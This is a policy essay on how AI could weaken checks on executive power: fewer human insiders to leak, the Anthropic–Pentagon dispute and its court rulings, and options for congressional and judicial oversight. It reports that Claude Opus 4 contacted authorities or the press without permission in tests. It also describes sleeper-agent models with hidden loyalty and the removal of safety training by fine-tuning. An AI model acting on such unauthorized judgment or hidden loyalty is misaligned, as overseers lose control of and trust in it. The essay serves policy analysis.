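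## Does AI remove the people who exposed or resisted earlier abuses?

Outsiders who cannot examine a secret program depend on insiders to tell them about it. If AI does the insiders' work, there may be no insiders left to do so. Spy satellites did not create this problem, because people still had to study the pictures.

### From many hands to a few

A president cannot carry out an order alone. Other people have to collect the messages, read them, write the legal opinion and keep the machines running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, resign or talk to a reporter, and employees who refuse to break the law are legally protected.

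AI agents in the same jobs would obey and keep quiet by default, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn that officials may give AI their most controversial work. An administration could escape exposure without replacing all of the nearly three million civilian employees, by starting with the few hundred whose work might cause a scandal.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) argues that human officials are sometimes wicked, but each can do only limited damage. A single AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies, so one bad choice in its design would affect every case it handled.

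Forethought worries about AI that is loyal to one person. After an election, an AI workforce that obeys the office of president would obey the next president, but one loyal to the previous leader would not, and it could help that leader ignore the result.

Forethought does not expect this kind of loyalty by default, because there would be pressure to make government AI follow the law, but it describes two ways that pressure might fail. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In the other, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with minimal checks for legality, and AI replaces the officials who resign in protest. The threat of mass resignations made President Bush back down in part in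 2004, but in this scenario resignations would help the president carry out the plan.

Developers could also hide a model's loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that behave normally until a cue appears. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are more likely than government officials to hide a model's loyalty, because they control the training.

An agency could replace its analysts with AI that anyone can buy, so none of this requires exclusive access. Exclusive access matters because it prevents outside researchers from testing the model. With a public model, they can give it thousands of illegal orders and count how often it refuses.

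### How many witnesses would remain

By January 2007, about 3,000 people had received clearance for the surveillance program that Bush approved in October 2001, according to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden leaked. Almost two-thirds were at the NSA, and most of the others were at the CIA and the FBI.

| Task | Who did it | What a 2026 model could take over |
|---|---|---|
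| Collection | Telephone company technicians, NSA engineers | Some software work, but not installing or repairing equipment |
| Analysis | NSA, CIA and FBI analysts and linguists | Most translation, first reading and summarizing |
| Following up leads | FBI agents | Searches of records, but not interviews |
| Legal review | One lawyer at first, a few more later | Drafting opinions, but not taking responsibility for them |
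| Authorization | The president and, usually, the attorney general | Nothing, unless they delegated it |

If AI did nine-tenths of the work at the three agencies and everyone else stayed, the program would need about 450 people. That is a guess, and probably a low one for 2026. The 3,000 includes everyone who ever had clearance, some of whom only received the results. In Epoch AI's tests of office work, no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff, so people would still have to check much of the analysis. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

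If each of *N* people has the same independent chance *p* of talking in any year, the expected wait for the first leak is 1/(*pN*) years, so fewer people means a longer wait. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure that roughly fits the warrantless wiretapping program. With 3,000 people, the expected wait is a little over three years, and *The New York Times* exposed that program after four. With 450 people, it is 22 years, which is closer to the 30 years that the telegram program lasted. With 20 people, it is 500 years. An administration could also choose a small staff for loyalty, which would lower *p* as well.

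This count seems to leave out some important people, including two of the best-known sources. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *Times* in 2004. He had no clearance for the program, but had noticed that certain wiretap applications went only to the attorney general and the chief judge of the surveillance court. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, learned that his company was copying internet traffic into a locked room in San Francisco, and took documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2006.

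AI would be slow to replace someone like Klein, who worked with cables. It could replace much of an office like Tamm's fairly soon, because the work there was mostly legal paperwork. An administration that automated only ordinary paperwork could lose the people who notice when something is wrong, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything.

### The fight over "any lawful use"

The companies that sell AI are a check that spy satellites lacked. Lockheed helped build CORONA but had no say in what it photographed. The telegraph companies came closer to being a check in the 1940s, but after receiving legal assurances, they cooperated for decades.

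Anthropic set limits on how the government could use its models, and the government punished it for keeping them. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a person making the decision.

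In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

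On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and told them that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If they refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

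Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

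Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. No American company had received that label before, according to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked his first designation in March and issued her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. She wrote that an unsupported claim of national security does not give the government unlimited power.

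Her evidence of a pretext was strong. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2, then emailed Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the NSA reportedly already had.

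The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

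The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intentions. The statute covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read these words broadly and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson objected that this would make any contractor a risk if it was willing to enforce terms the department considered unreasonable. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes both opinions.

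In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The government has so far lost under one statute and won under the other, so Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk remains in force.

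### Should a vendor set the limits?

The government behaved poorly, but it had a serious argument about who should decide. As Fried explains, terms such as "mass surveillance" and "human in the loop" are vague, and somebody has to interpret them. In a democracy, legislatures, courts and military commanders normally do that. If every vendor wrote its own rules, an operation could comply with one company's policy and violate another's. A supplier that could withdraw in a crisis would also have leverage over the state. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

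Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would accept this argument. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, who might next demand something less attractive than a ban on mass surveillance.

A contract clause that permits "any lawful use" constrains the executive less than it seems to, because the executive usually makes the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret. When government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping in 2001, a contractor bound by such a clause would have had little basis for refusing to help. The clause limits the government only if the law covers the new technology and someone outside the executive can check whether officials follow that law.

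Anthropic also had no direct view of how the department used Claude, and its terms were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Even Anthropic would therefore find it hard to confirm the press reports, which Ball cited in June, that the NSA had honored the company's limits.

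A vendor can object in public. Because Anthropic did so, Americans learned about the dispute over surveillance limits while it was still going on, which the telegraph companies' customers never did. But Anthropic faced serious consequences for objecting. Other suppliers saw this, and the department could turn to them instead. A vendor has leverage only while its model is clearly better than its rivals' models, or while those rivals insist on the same limits.

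### Training a model to refuse

A vendor cannot control a model after delivering it, so the only limits sure to remain are those trained into it. O'Keefe and several co-authors developed this idea in a 2025 proposal for "law-following AI". A government AI agent built this way would refuse an illegal order, even from the official in charge of it. They contrasted such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals when they could get away with it.

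O'Keefe has since stressed a weakness in the proposal. Clever AI systems will be good at finding loopholes in the law, and using a loophole is legal by definition. A law-following model also needs someone to tell it what the law is. A model trained to treat the Justice Department's opinions as binding would have accepted the secret opinions of 2001, even though they did not mention *Youngstown*.

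Some developers ask their models to do more than obey the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, points out that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out their use for persecution or mass surveillance.

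Neither company wants its models to leak information, however. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because its judgment is not good enough and a mistake could do great harm. The rule is sensible for a system that talks to millions of people and often misunderstands what they are doing. But it means that Claude could refuse to take part in an abuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire, but couldn't expose one by calling a reporter, as an analyst might.

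Tests suggest that AI models can't even be relied on to refuse improper orders. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people earned money from die rolls that an agent reported for them. Human agents often refused an instruction to cheat as much as possible, even when refusing cost them money, while language models usually obeyed. Warnings against cheating helped, but general ones worked less well than specific ones. Newer models may behave better, and misreporting die rolls is very different from spying on a senator. Still, the experiment compared human and AI subordinates given the same improper order, which is the relevant comparison here.

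Models have also made the opposite mistake. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to tools such as email and told it to act boldly. When the model came across apparent fraud, it sometimes contacted the authorities or the press without permission. Developers treat such whistleblowing as a fault to fix, and an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to buy a model that did it.

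### Why a government version might obey more

Government agencies have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make Claude usable for its mission. Intelligence analysts have to read about bombs and assassinations, and a model that refused to discuss them would be useless for that work.

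But the same adjustments can remove refusals that protect the public. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, but the monitoring in Claude Gov cannot intervene. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The Defense Department and its contractors test each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. If a government model refused an unlawful order, officials would learn of it first, and they could ask for a different model.

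Officials who held the weights could remove a model's safety training themselves. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but whoever holds the weights can keep retraining a model until it complies.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage developers from building refusals into their models. The case was about contract terms, but if a company's motives do not matter, the department could try to apply the same reasoning to a model trained to decline certain orders, since it too would "deny" the military a function it wanted. At the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals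 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was talking about AI's unpredictability, but a model that reliably refused illegal orders would also fit his description.

### Copies, logs and locked rooms

Obedient AI should be compared with how officials actually behaved. NSA staff handled Americans' telegrams for three decades, and none stopped the program. The lawyers who rebelled in 2004 changed part of the Bush administration's surveillance but did not tell the public. A well-trained model might refuse improper orders more often than an employee who is afraid of losing their income.

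Human employees have sometimes served as a check on abuse because people differ. If one employee in 100 would refuse to take part in an abuse, an office of 1,000 people would have about ten who refuse. An office that runs 1,000 copies of one model may have no refusals or 1,000, because the copies respond in much the same way. If they all refused, they would stop an abuse more completely than any human workforce ever has. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, which would restore some of that variety.

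An official who asks a person to break the law creates a witness, even if that person refuses. A model that refuses in one session may have no memory of the request in the next, so the official can reword it and try again.

A complete log would solve that problem, and AI could be better than people here because software can record every instruction it receives and every step it takes. Investigators would not have to depend on memories or one man's notes, as they largely did for the White House meeting of March 10, 2004. Officials might also not give an order if they knew the next administration could read its exact words.

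But the executive would normally hold the logs, and it has destroyed embarrassing records before, as the NSA did in 1974 with the name files that covered members of Congress. Logs would also record which employees had looked at what, so an administration could use them to find a leaker. They would substitute for witnesses only if someone outside the executive had a copy, or at least a right to read them that the executive could not cancel.

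People will still run the data centers, and they could in principle switch off a system that was doing something terrible, but they would have trouble knowing when to. Klein could see a locked room and work out where the cables went, but a technician who replaces a failed server has no way to tell whether it was translating Russian radio traffic or reading a senator's mail.

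## Can Congress and the courts offset the advantage?

Congress paid for the country's spy satellites, but until 1999 its members could not buy images sharp enough to substitute for the ones those satellites took. A commercial AI model costs an office no more than a monthly subscription. By the summer of 2026, staff in both chambers were using chatbots to write speeches, sort mail and prepare questions for hearings. Congress and the courts can therefore come much closer to matching the executive's AI than they ever came to matching its satellites, but they still lack the executive's staff, records and ability to act first.

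### What Congress and the courts may use

The House approved its first AI policy in the summer of 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration (2024). Two years later its staff could use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 and that staff were using roughly half of them. Staff may not enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or let AI make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Most of the staff the newspaper interviewed did not know these rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

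The House's Copilot also refuses to criticize politicians or parties. This makes it less useful to people whose job includes investigating a president, although they can use the other chatbots.

The Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in March 2026. The memo, which 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate*, lists drafting, summarizing, briefing papers and research among Copilot's uses and offers each employee a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. But McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the center of the AI safety debate. According to Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, those tools include AI agents such as Claude Code, which can carry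 out long tasks on their own.

Caution is reasonable because an agent that can open a senator's files and email can also leak or delete them. But the Senate's own rules have kept its staff from using agents for much longer than the Commerce Department kept Americans from using Fable 5.

The rules for classified work are less clear. After the March approval, neither party's spokesperson on the Senate Intelligence Committee would explain how aides who handle classified material and oversee the NSA may use chatbots, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

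Congress's support agencies have begun to build their own tools. GAO has one tool that searches audits of organizations that spend federal money and predicts where problems are likely, and another that sorts public comments on proposed regulations. The Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would help the Congressional Research Service analyze legislation. Robert Newlen, the acting librarian, warned that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

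The federal courts' central office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that allows judges to use AI too and covers purchasing and security, FedScoop reports. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Judges have tried AI for jury instructions, case histories and questions to ask at hearings. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

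Errors made by AI have also embarrassed the courts. In 2025 Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate each withdrew an order containing errors introduced by AI. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent their explanations to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A court that relies on a model to check the government's claims must also be able to check the model.

### A hundred to one

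The rounded figures below are for 2025 and 2026.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Nearly 3 million civilians | Most of about $7 trillion in federal spending |
| Congress and its agencies | About 30,000 | About $7 billion |
| GAO alone | About 3,500 | About $810 million |
| Congressional Research Service alone | About 600 | About $136 million |
| Federal courts | About 30,000 | About $9 billion |

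Most of the $7 trillion federal budget goes to benefits, interest and weapons, so staff numbers are a fairer way to compare the executive with Congress. The executive has about 100 civilian employees for each of Congress's 30,000, many of whom are police officers, librarians and maintenance workers.

The gap in AI spending may be even wider. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. In March 2026, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing legislatures, asked House appropriators for $2.15 million to train House staff, update House technology and let support agencies test AI tools (Wilson 2026). That request and the Library of Congress's together came to less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's July awards.

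Congress has often reduced its own capacity. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. GAO has fewer employees than in the early 1990s, when it had more than 5,000. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, though the final law did not make that cut. The president nominates GAO's head from candidates that a congressional commission recommends. The agency had only an acting head in April 2026, when it presented its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown 2026).

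If AI made every government employee five times as productive, the ratio would still be 100 to 1. But an overseer can check a sample of the executive's decisions instead of reviewing every one. Suppose an agency's software gets 1 percent of asylum claims wrong. An auditor who checks 300 claims at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the software decided ten thousand claims or ten million. A small GAO team can therefore audit routine mass decisions even at a very large automated agency.

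Rare abuses are harder to catch by sampling. To have the same chance of finding an abuse that happens once in a million searches, such as a search of a senator's mail, the auditor would have to check about three million searches. No human team could check that many, but a cheap AI model could make a first pass for $1,200, at the mid-2026 price of 0.04 cents per answer. If the model raised a false alarm once in every thousand searches, a few investigators could still do the tedious work of sorting through about 3,000 false alarms to find perhaps three real abuses.

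All of this depends on getting the records. GAO has a legal right to agency documents and can sue for them, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. AI therefore narrows the gap between the executive and Congress when GAO can demand the files, as with an asylum system, but it could widen the gap for an intelligence program, where AI speeds up the executive's work and Congress has no records to analyze.

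### Why equal tools would not give equal power

Even if Congress had the same models as the White House, its members would still have to agree on what to do with them. As O'Keefe and colleagues put it, Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", and its members often put their party ahead of their institution. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. An AI model would not have helped Congress much, because its members already knew what he was doing but didn't have the votes to stop him.

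O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help members of Congress negotiate and draft bipartisan laws quickly. It might help them find a compromise sooner when they want one, but it would not give the president's allies a reason to oppose him.

The executive also acts first. Six days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask what risk the department had found and whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). They wanted an answer by the end of the following week, and the episode was over less than two weeks after they wrote.

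Congress has stronger tools than a letter, but they take longer. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after litigation and a change of president. An AI model from the start of that dispute would have been several generations out of date by the end.

Courts cannot start a case themselves. The Constitution limits them to actual cases, so they need a plaintiff who has suffered harm, knows about it and can show who caused it. Anthropic met all these conditions, and it still took four weeks, which is quick for a court, to get from Trump's order in February to Judge Lin's first injunction. An automated cyberattack might be over in minutes, and the judge could then only decide on compensation. Faster legal research would not help, because the delay comes mostly before the case reaches the court and from each side's right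 to be heard.

Like the executive, Congress can choose which AI tools it buys, so it does not necessarily lose one when the president has a dispute with the supplier. House staff could still use Claude in August, six months after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop it. But Congress lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else.

### The double black box

The best-known name for this problem comes from *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer. The inner box is the AI model, which may produce conclusions that even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps outsiders from seeing the model, its data or what officials did with its answers.

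Suppose an intelligence agency's model marks a charity as a front for terrorists. With an older system, a cleared congressional aide could ask the analyst why, and the analyst could point to a bank transfer. The analyst may now have only the model's score and a plausible explanation that the model generated afterward, which may not describe how it reached the score. The aide would then have no way to learn why the charity was marked, even if the agency cooperated.

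People's reasoning is opaque too, and even a confident analyst may be wrong about why he suspected the charity. But an investigator can test a model in ways that would be impossible with a person. She could run the same file 1,000 times, change only the charity's religion, and count how often the answer changed. This would show whether religion affected the answer, which is usually what a court or committee needs to know, though it would not explain the model's reasoning.

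Anyone testing a secret model needs the model, the relevant file and permission. Secrecy therefore makes the model's opacity, which Deeks calls the inner box, a much worse problem than it would be alone. Outside researchers can test a public model thoroughly without understanding its internal workings, but a secret model that officials don't understand may get no independent test. Deeks's combination of secrecy and opacity is new, but most of the harm comes from secrecy, which is the older problem.

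In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks suggested regulating the riskiest national security AI as the law regulates covert action. The president must approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. That would at least make one person responsible. But briefing members of Congress achieved little with warrantless wiretapping, and a briefing about a model that nobody can explain would be even less useful to them.

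### How courts lose sight of secrets

The state secrets privilege took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court sided with the government without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, describes maintenance failures and contains little about the equipment.

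Under the *Reynolds* rule, the head of a department must personally claim the state secrets privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, and may do so without looking at the evidence. If the judge finds such a danger, the evidence is excluded, however badly the other side needs it. Sometimes the lawsuit ends because neither side can argue it without the secret. FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, requires judges to examine some of this evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held in 2022 that the law had not displaced the privilege.

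Many cases fail even earlier, because plaintiffs cannot prove that a secret program affected them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law by five votes to four. The lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the NSA had intercepted their calls, and the majority called their fears speculative. Four months later, Snowden's leak revealed the bulk collection of telephone records. Other plaintiffs used one of his documents to show that they had standing to sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection illegal.

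Judges usually defer to presidents on security, partly because the executive branch knows more than they do. They also treat some decisions as political questions, which no court may review.

The doctrines that limit court review of government secrets mostly predate AI. In 1953, the Supreme Court let the government withhold an accident report that no judge had read. AI could make it much harder, however, for plaintiffs to show that they were surveilled, because they have so often depended on a leak. If software replaces the people who leak, fewer victims will learn that they have a case.

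AI could also make some evidence easier to examine. A judge can read a log of what officials asked a model to do, or order the government to run the model again with the plaintiff's name changed, without releasing the log or the results to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer to the executive if AI gives judges comparable expertise. Comparable expertise would weaken one reason for deference, but a judge might still decline to second-guess a military decision because voters hold the president responsible for it.

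Congress could require judges to examine the evidence before they accept a claim of state secrets. A 2008 Senate bill to require this failed. In criminal cases, a 1980 law already requires the government to offer a safe substitute for secret evidence that a defendant needs, or risk having the charge dismissed. Applying a similar rule to civil lawsuits would give courts more power over AI than access to any chatbot would.

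### Law, politics and many watchers

Two books about the presidency after 2001 disagree about whether courts and statutes were ever the main restraint on presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain a modern president. Congress hands over broad powers in advance, and in a crisis legislators and judges arrive late and defer. Presidents hold back mainly because they need votes, public approval and other people's cooperation. A president the public distrusts gets less done, so he may limit himself in visible ways, such as appointing members of the other party or publishing his reasons.

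Jack Goldsmith's *Power and Constraint* (2012) describes a president who was heavily watched during the same decade. In his account, journalists, human rights lawyers, inspectors general, government lawyers, judges and congressional committees each saw part of what the executive did and passed it on. Goldsmith argues that their scrutiny forced the Bush administration to change its policies, and that President Obama kept many of those policies partly because they had survived that scrutiny.

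If Posner and Vermeule are right, confused judges and outdated statutes matter less for AI than O'Keefe and colleagues fear, as long as voters can see the results. Their theory fits the June restrictions fairly well, since the administration backed down without any new law after the restrictions had hurt an American company, its customers and parts of the NSA. The theory fits the administration's unpublished framework for testing models less well, since the White House had still not released it by November, despite distrust.

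Political restraint works best on actions people notice. A hospital that loses federal funding will complain, regardless of what software wrote the order. But if a model secretly reads a candidate's messages, the candidate won't know to complain and voters can't punish the intrusion. AI could also weaken the need for cooperation that Posner and Vermeule rely on, because a president with an automated workforce depends on fewer people.

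Goldsmith's theory implies that AI will help the watchers outside government and reduce the number inside. With AI, a reporter can search 100,000 leaked pages in an afternoon, but only if someone leaks them. Some of the inside watchers are also easier to remove than they were in 2012. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate agencies from within. That September, a judge ruled that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

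Insiders and reporters exposed the wiretapping abuses, which supports Goldsmith's theory, but Congress then legalized much of the program, which supports Posner and Vermeule's. Under either theory, a secret use of AI goes unchecked if no outsider discovers it.

### If the old checks can be strengthened

On the continuity view, Congress should make the executive publish more and decide faster. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret tests. A company could look up how long an encryption key had to be before the rules applied, while the government's own methods stayed classified. She wants something similar for AI, with public criteria for which models the government will review, a maximum length for each review, and release by default when that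 limit passes. Each restriction would need a written reason and a legal basis.

A numerical threshold, such as the 10²⁶ training operations in the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would be easy to publish but not very accurate. De Mooy notes that developers can stay below such a threshold and then make a model much more capable with cheaper additional training. A test of dangerous abilities is a better measure, but publishing its details would help people design around it.

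De Mooy would also require yearly public statistics, summaries for Congress, and notice to an inspector general or Congress whenever the reviewers failed to report. If they kept failing, the reviewers' authority would expire. The expiration matters because the executive has ignored many reporting deadlines with few consequences. The other requirements have few drawbacks beyond the staff time they take and the risk that a summary reveals something useful to an attacker.

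The Center for American Progress proposes judicial review, and perhaps a congressional override, of any decision to restrict a model. The override would be weak because Congress no longer has a legislative veto. It can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which requires two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it. A stronger check would make every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it. The president would then need a majority in Congress to keep a restriction in place.

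Several bills from 2026 address parts of this problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents reported to it. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and limits on executive restrictions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department could set safety rules.

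The first four bills were still proposals in August, and Sanders and Casar introduced theirs on September 23. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Better oversight offices would help under either view. Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI with technical staff and clearance to see classified systems, a revived technology office for Congress, and court-appointed AI experts. He also acknowledges that the agencies might capture the inspector, and that members of Congress might understand a system well and still defer to the president.

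### If they cannot

On the difference view, Congress and the courts would need capabilities or powers of their own. Better reports would not be enough, because the executive would write them about systems that outsiders could not test and insiders would not expose.

One option is for Congress to require that whenever an agency gets a model before the public does, GAO and the courts' administrative office get it on the same day. They could use it for audits and to defend their own computers. Defense may be the more useful of the two, since a jump in hacking ability threatens Congress's networks before a model goes on sale. A committee might also run classified models in a secure facility, provided the executive could not withdraw them at will.

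Giving Congress and the courts access to a dangerous model would increase their power, but it would also make the model more likely to escape. Suppose each organization that holds the model has an independent 1 percent chance a year of letting it escape. If the executive, Congress and the courts each held it, the yearly risk would be about 3 percent (1 − 0.99³), up from 1 percent with the executive alone. But about 40 organizations had Mythos Preview in April 2026, which would put the risk at 33 percent, and adding Congress and the courts would raise it only to 34 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the holders would not be equally careful. Still, adding Congress and the courts increases the risk much less when dozens of companies already have the model than when the executive would otherwise hold it alone. The danger is much smaller if Congress and the courts use the model on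 its developer's computers, because the developer can cut off a careless user but cannot recall stolen weights.

Another option is to keep several independent organizations at the frontier, as Forethought recommends. Having several companies is not enough, because the administration restrained both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. Congress would also have to limit how export controls can be used to restrict Americans' access, or make sure that some capable models were beyond the president's reach. Open-weight models meet that condition best, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Having more frontier developers also gives thieves more targets and means that more rivals have to agree before anyone slows down.

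The third option is to limit what the executive may do with AI, regardless of who else has access to it. O'Keefe proposes that Congress forbid the use of AI in certain sensitive work, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, unless Congress has approved the particular system by law. The president would submit a description of the model, its safeguards, its test results and who could use it. Congress could then approve it for a limited time or demand changes. Narrow tools and testing would not need individual approval. O'Keefe also proposes judging each system separately to address the loopholes that law-following AI could exploit.

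Congress is bad at stopping a president, but under this proposal the system would stay switched off if Congress deadlocked, so delay would no longer favor the president. To advise members, O'Keefe wants a Congressional AI Research Office with its own experts and secure computers, separate staff for each party, and some nonpartisan staff. He concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that giving it this job could slow useful work. For example, investigators might have to wait months for a tool that could find kidnapped children.

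Model updates would be a constant problem for congressional approval. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. If every new model needed a vote, approved systems would always be out of date, but if an agency could replace the model freely, it could end up using a system Congress had not approved. O'Keefe would let Congress specify which changes an agency may make, but somebody would still have to decide whether a much more capable model counted as routine maintenance.

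A president would probably veto the original law, and Rozenshtein warns that any limit on presidential power faces this problem. Enforcing the law would be even harder. O'Keefe proposes punishing officials and vendors who willfully break the ban, and compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for officials to willfully spend money Congress has not provided. Apparently nobody has ever been convicted under that act. Federal prosecutors work for the president, so charges would usually have to wait for the next administration, and a departing president could pardon everyone involved.
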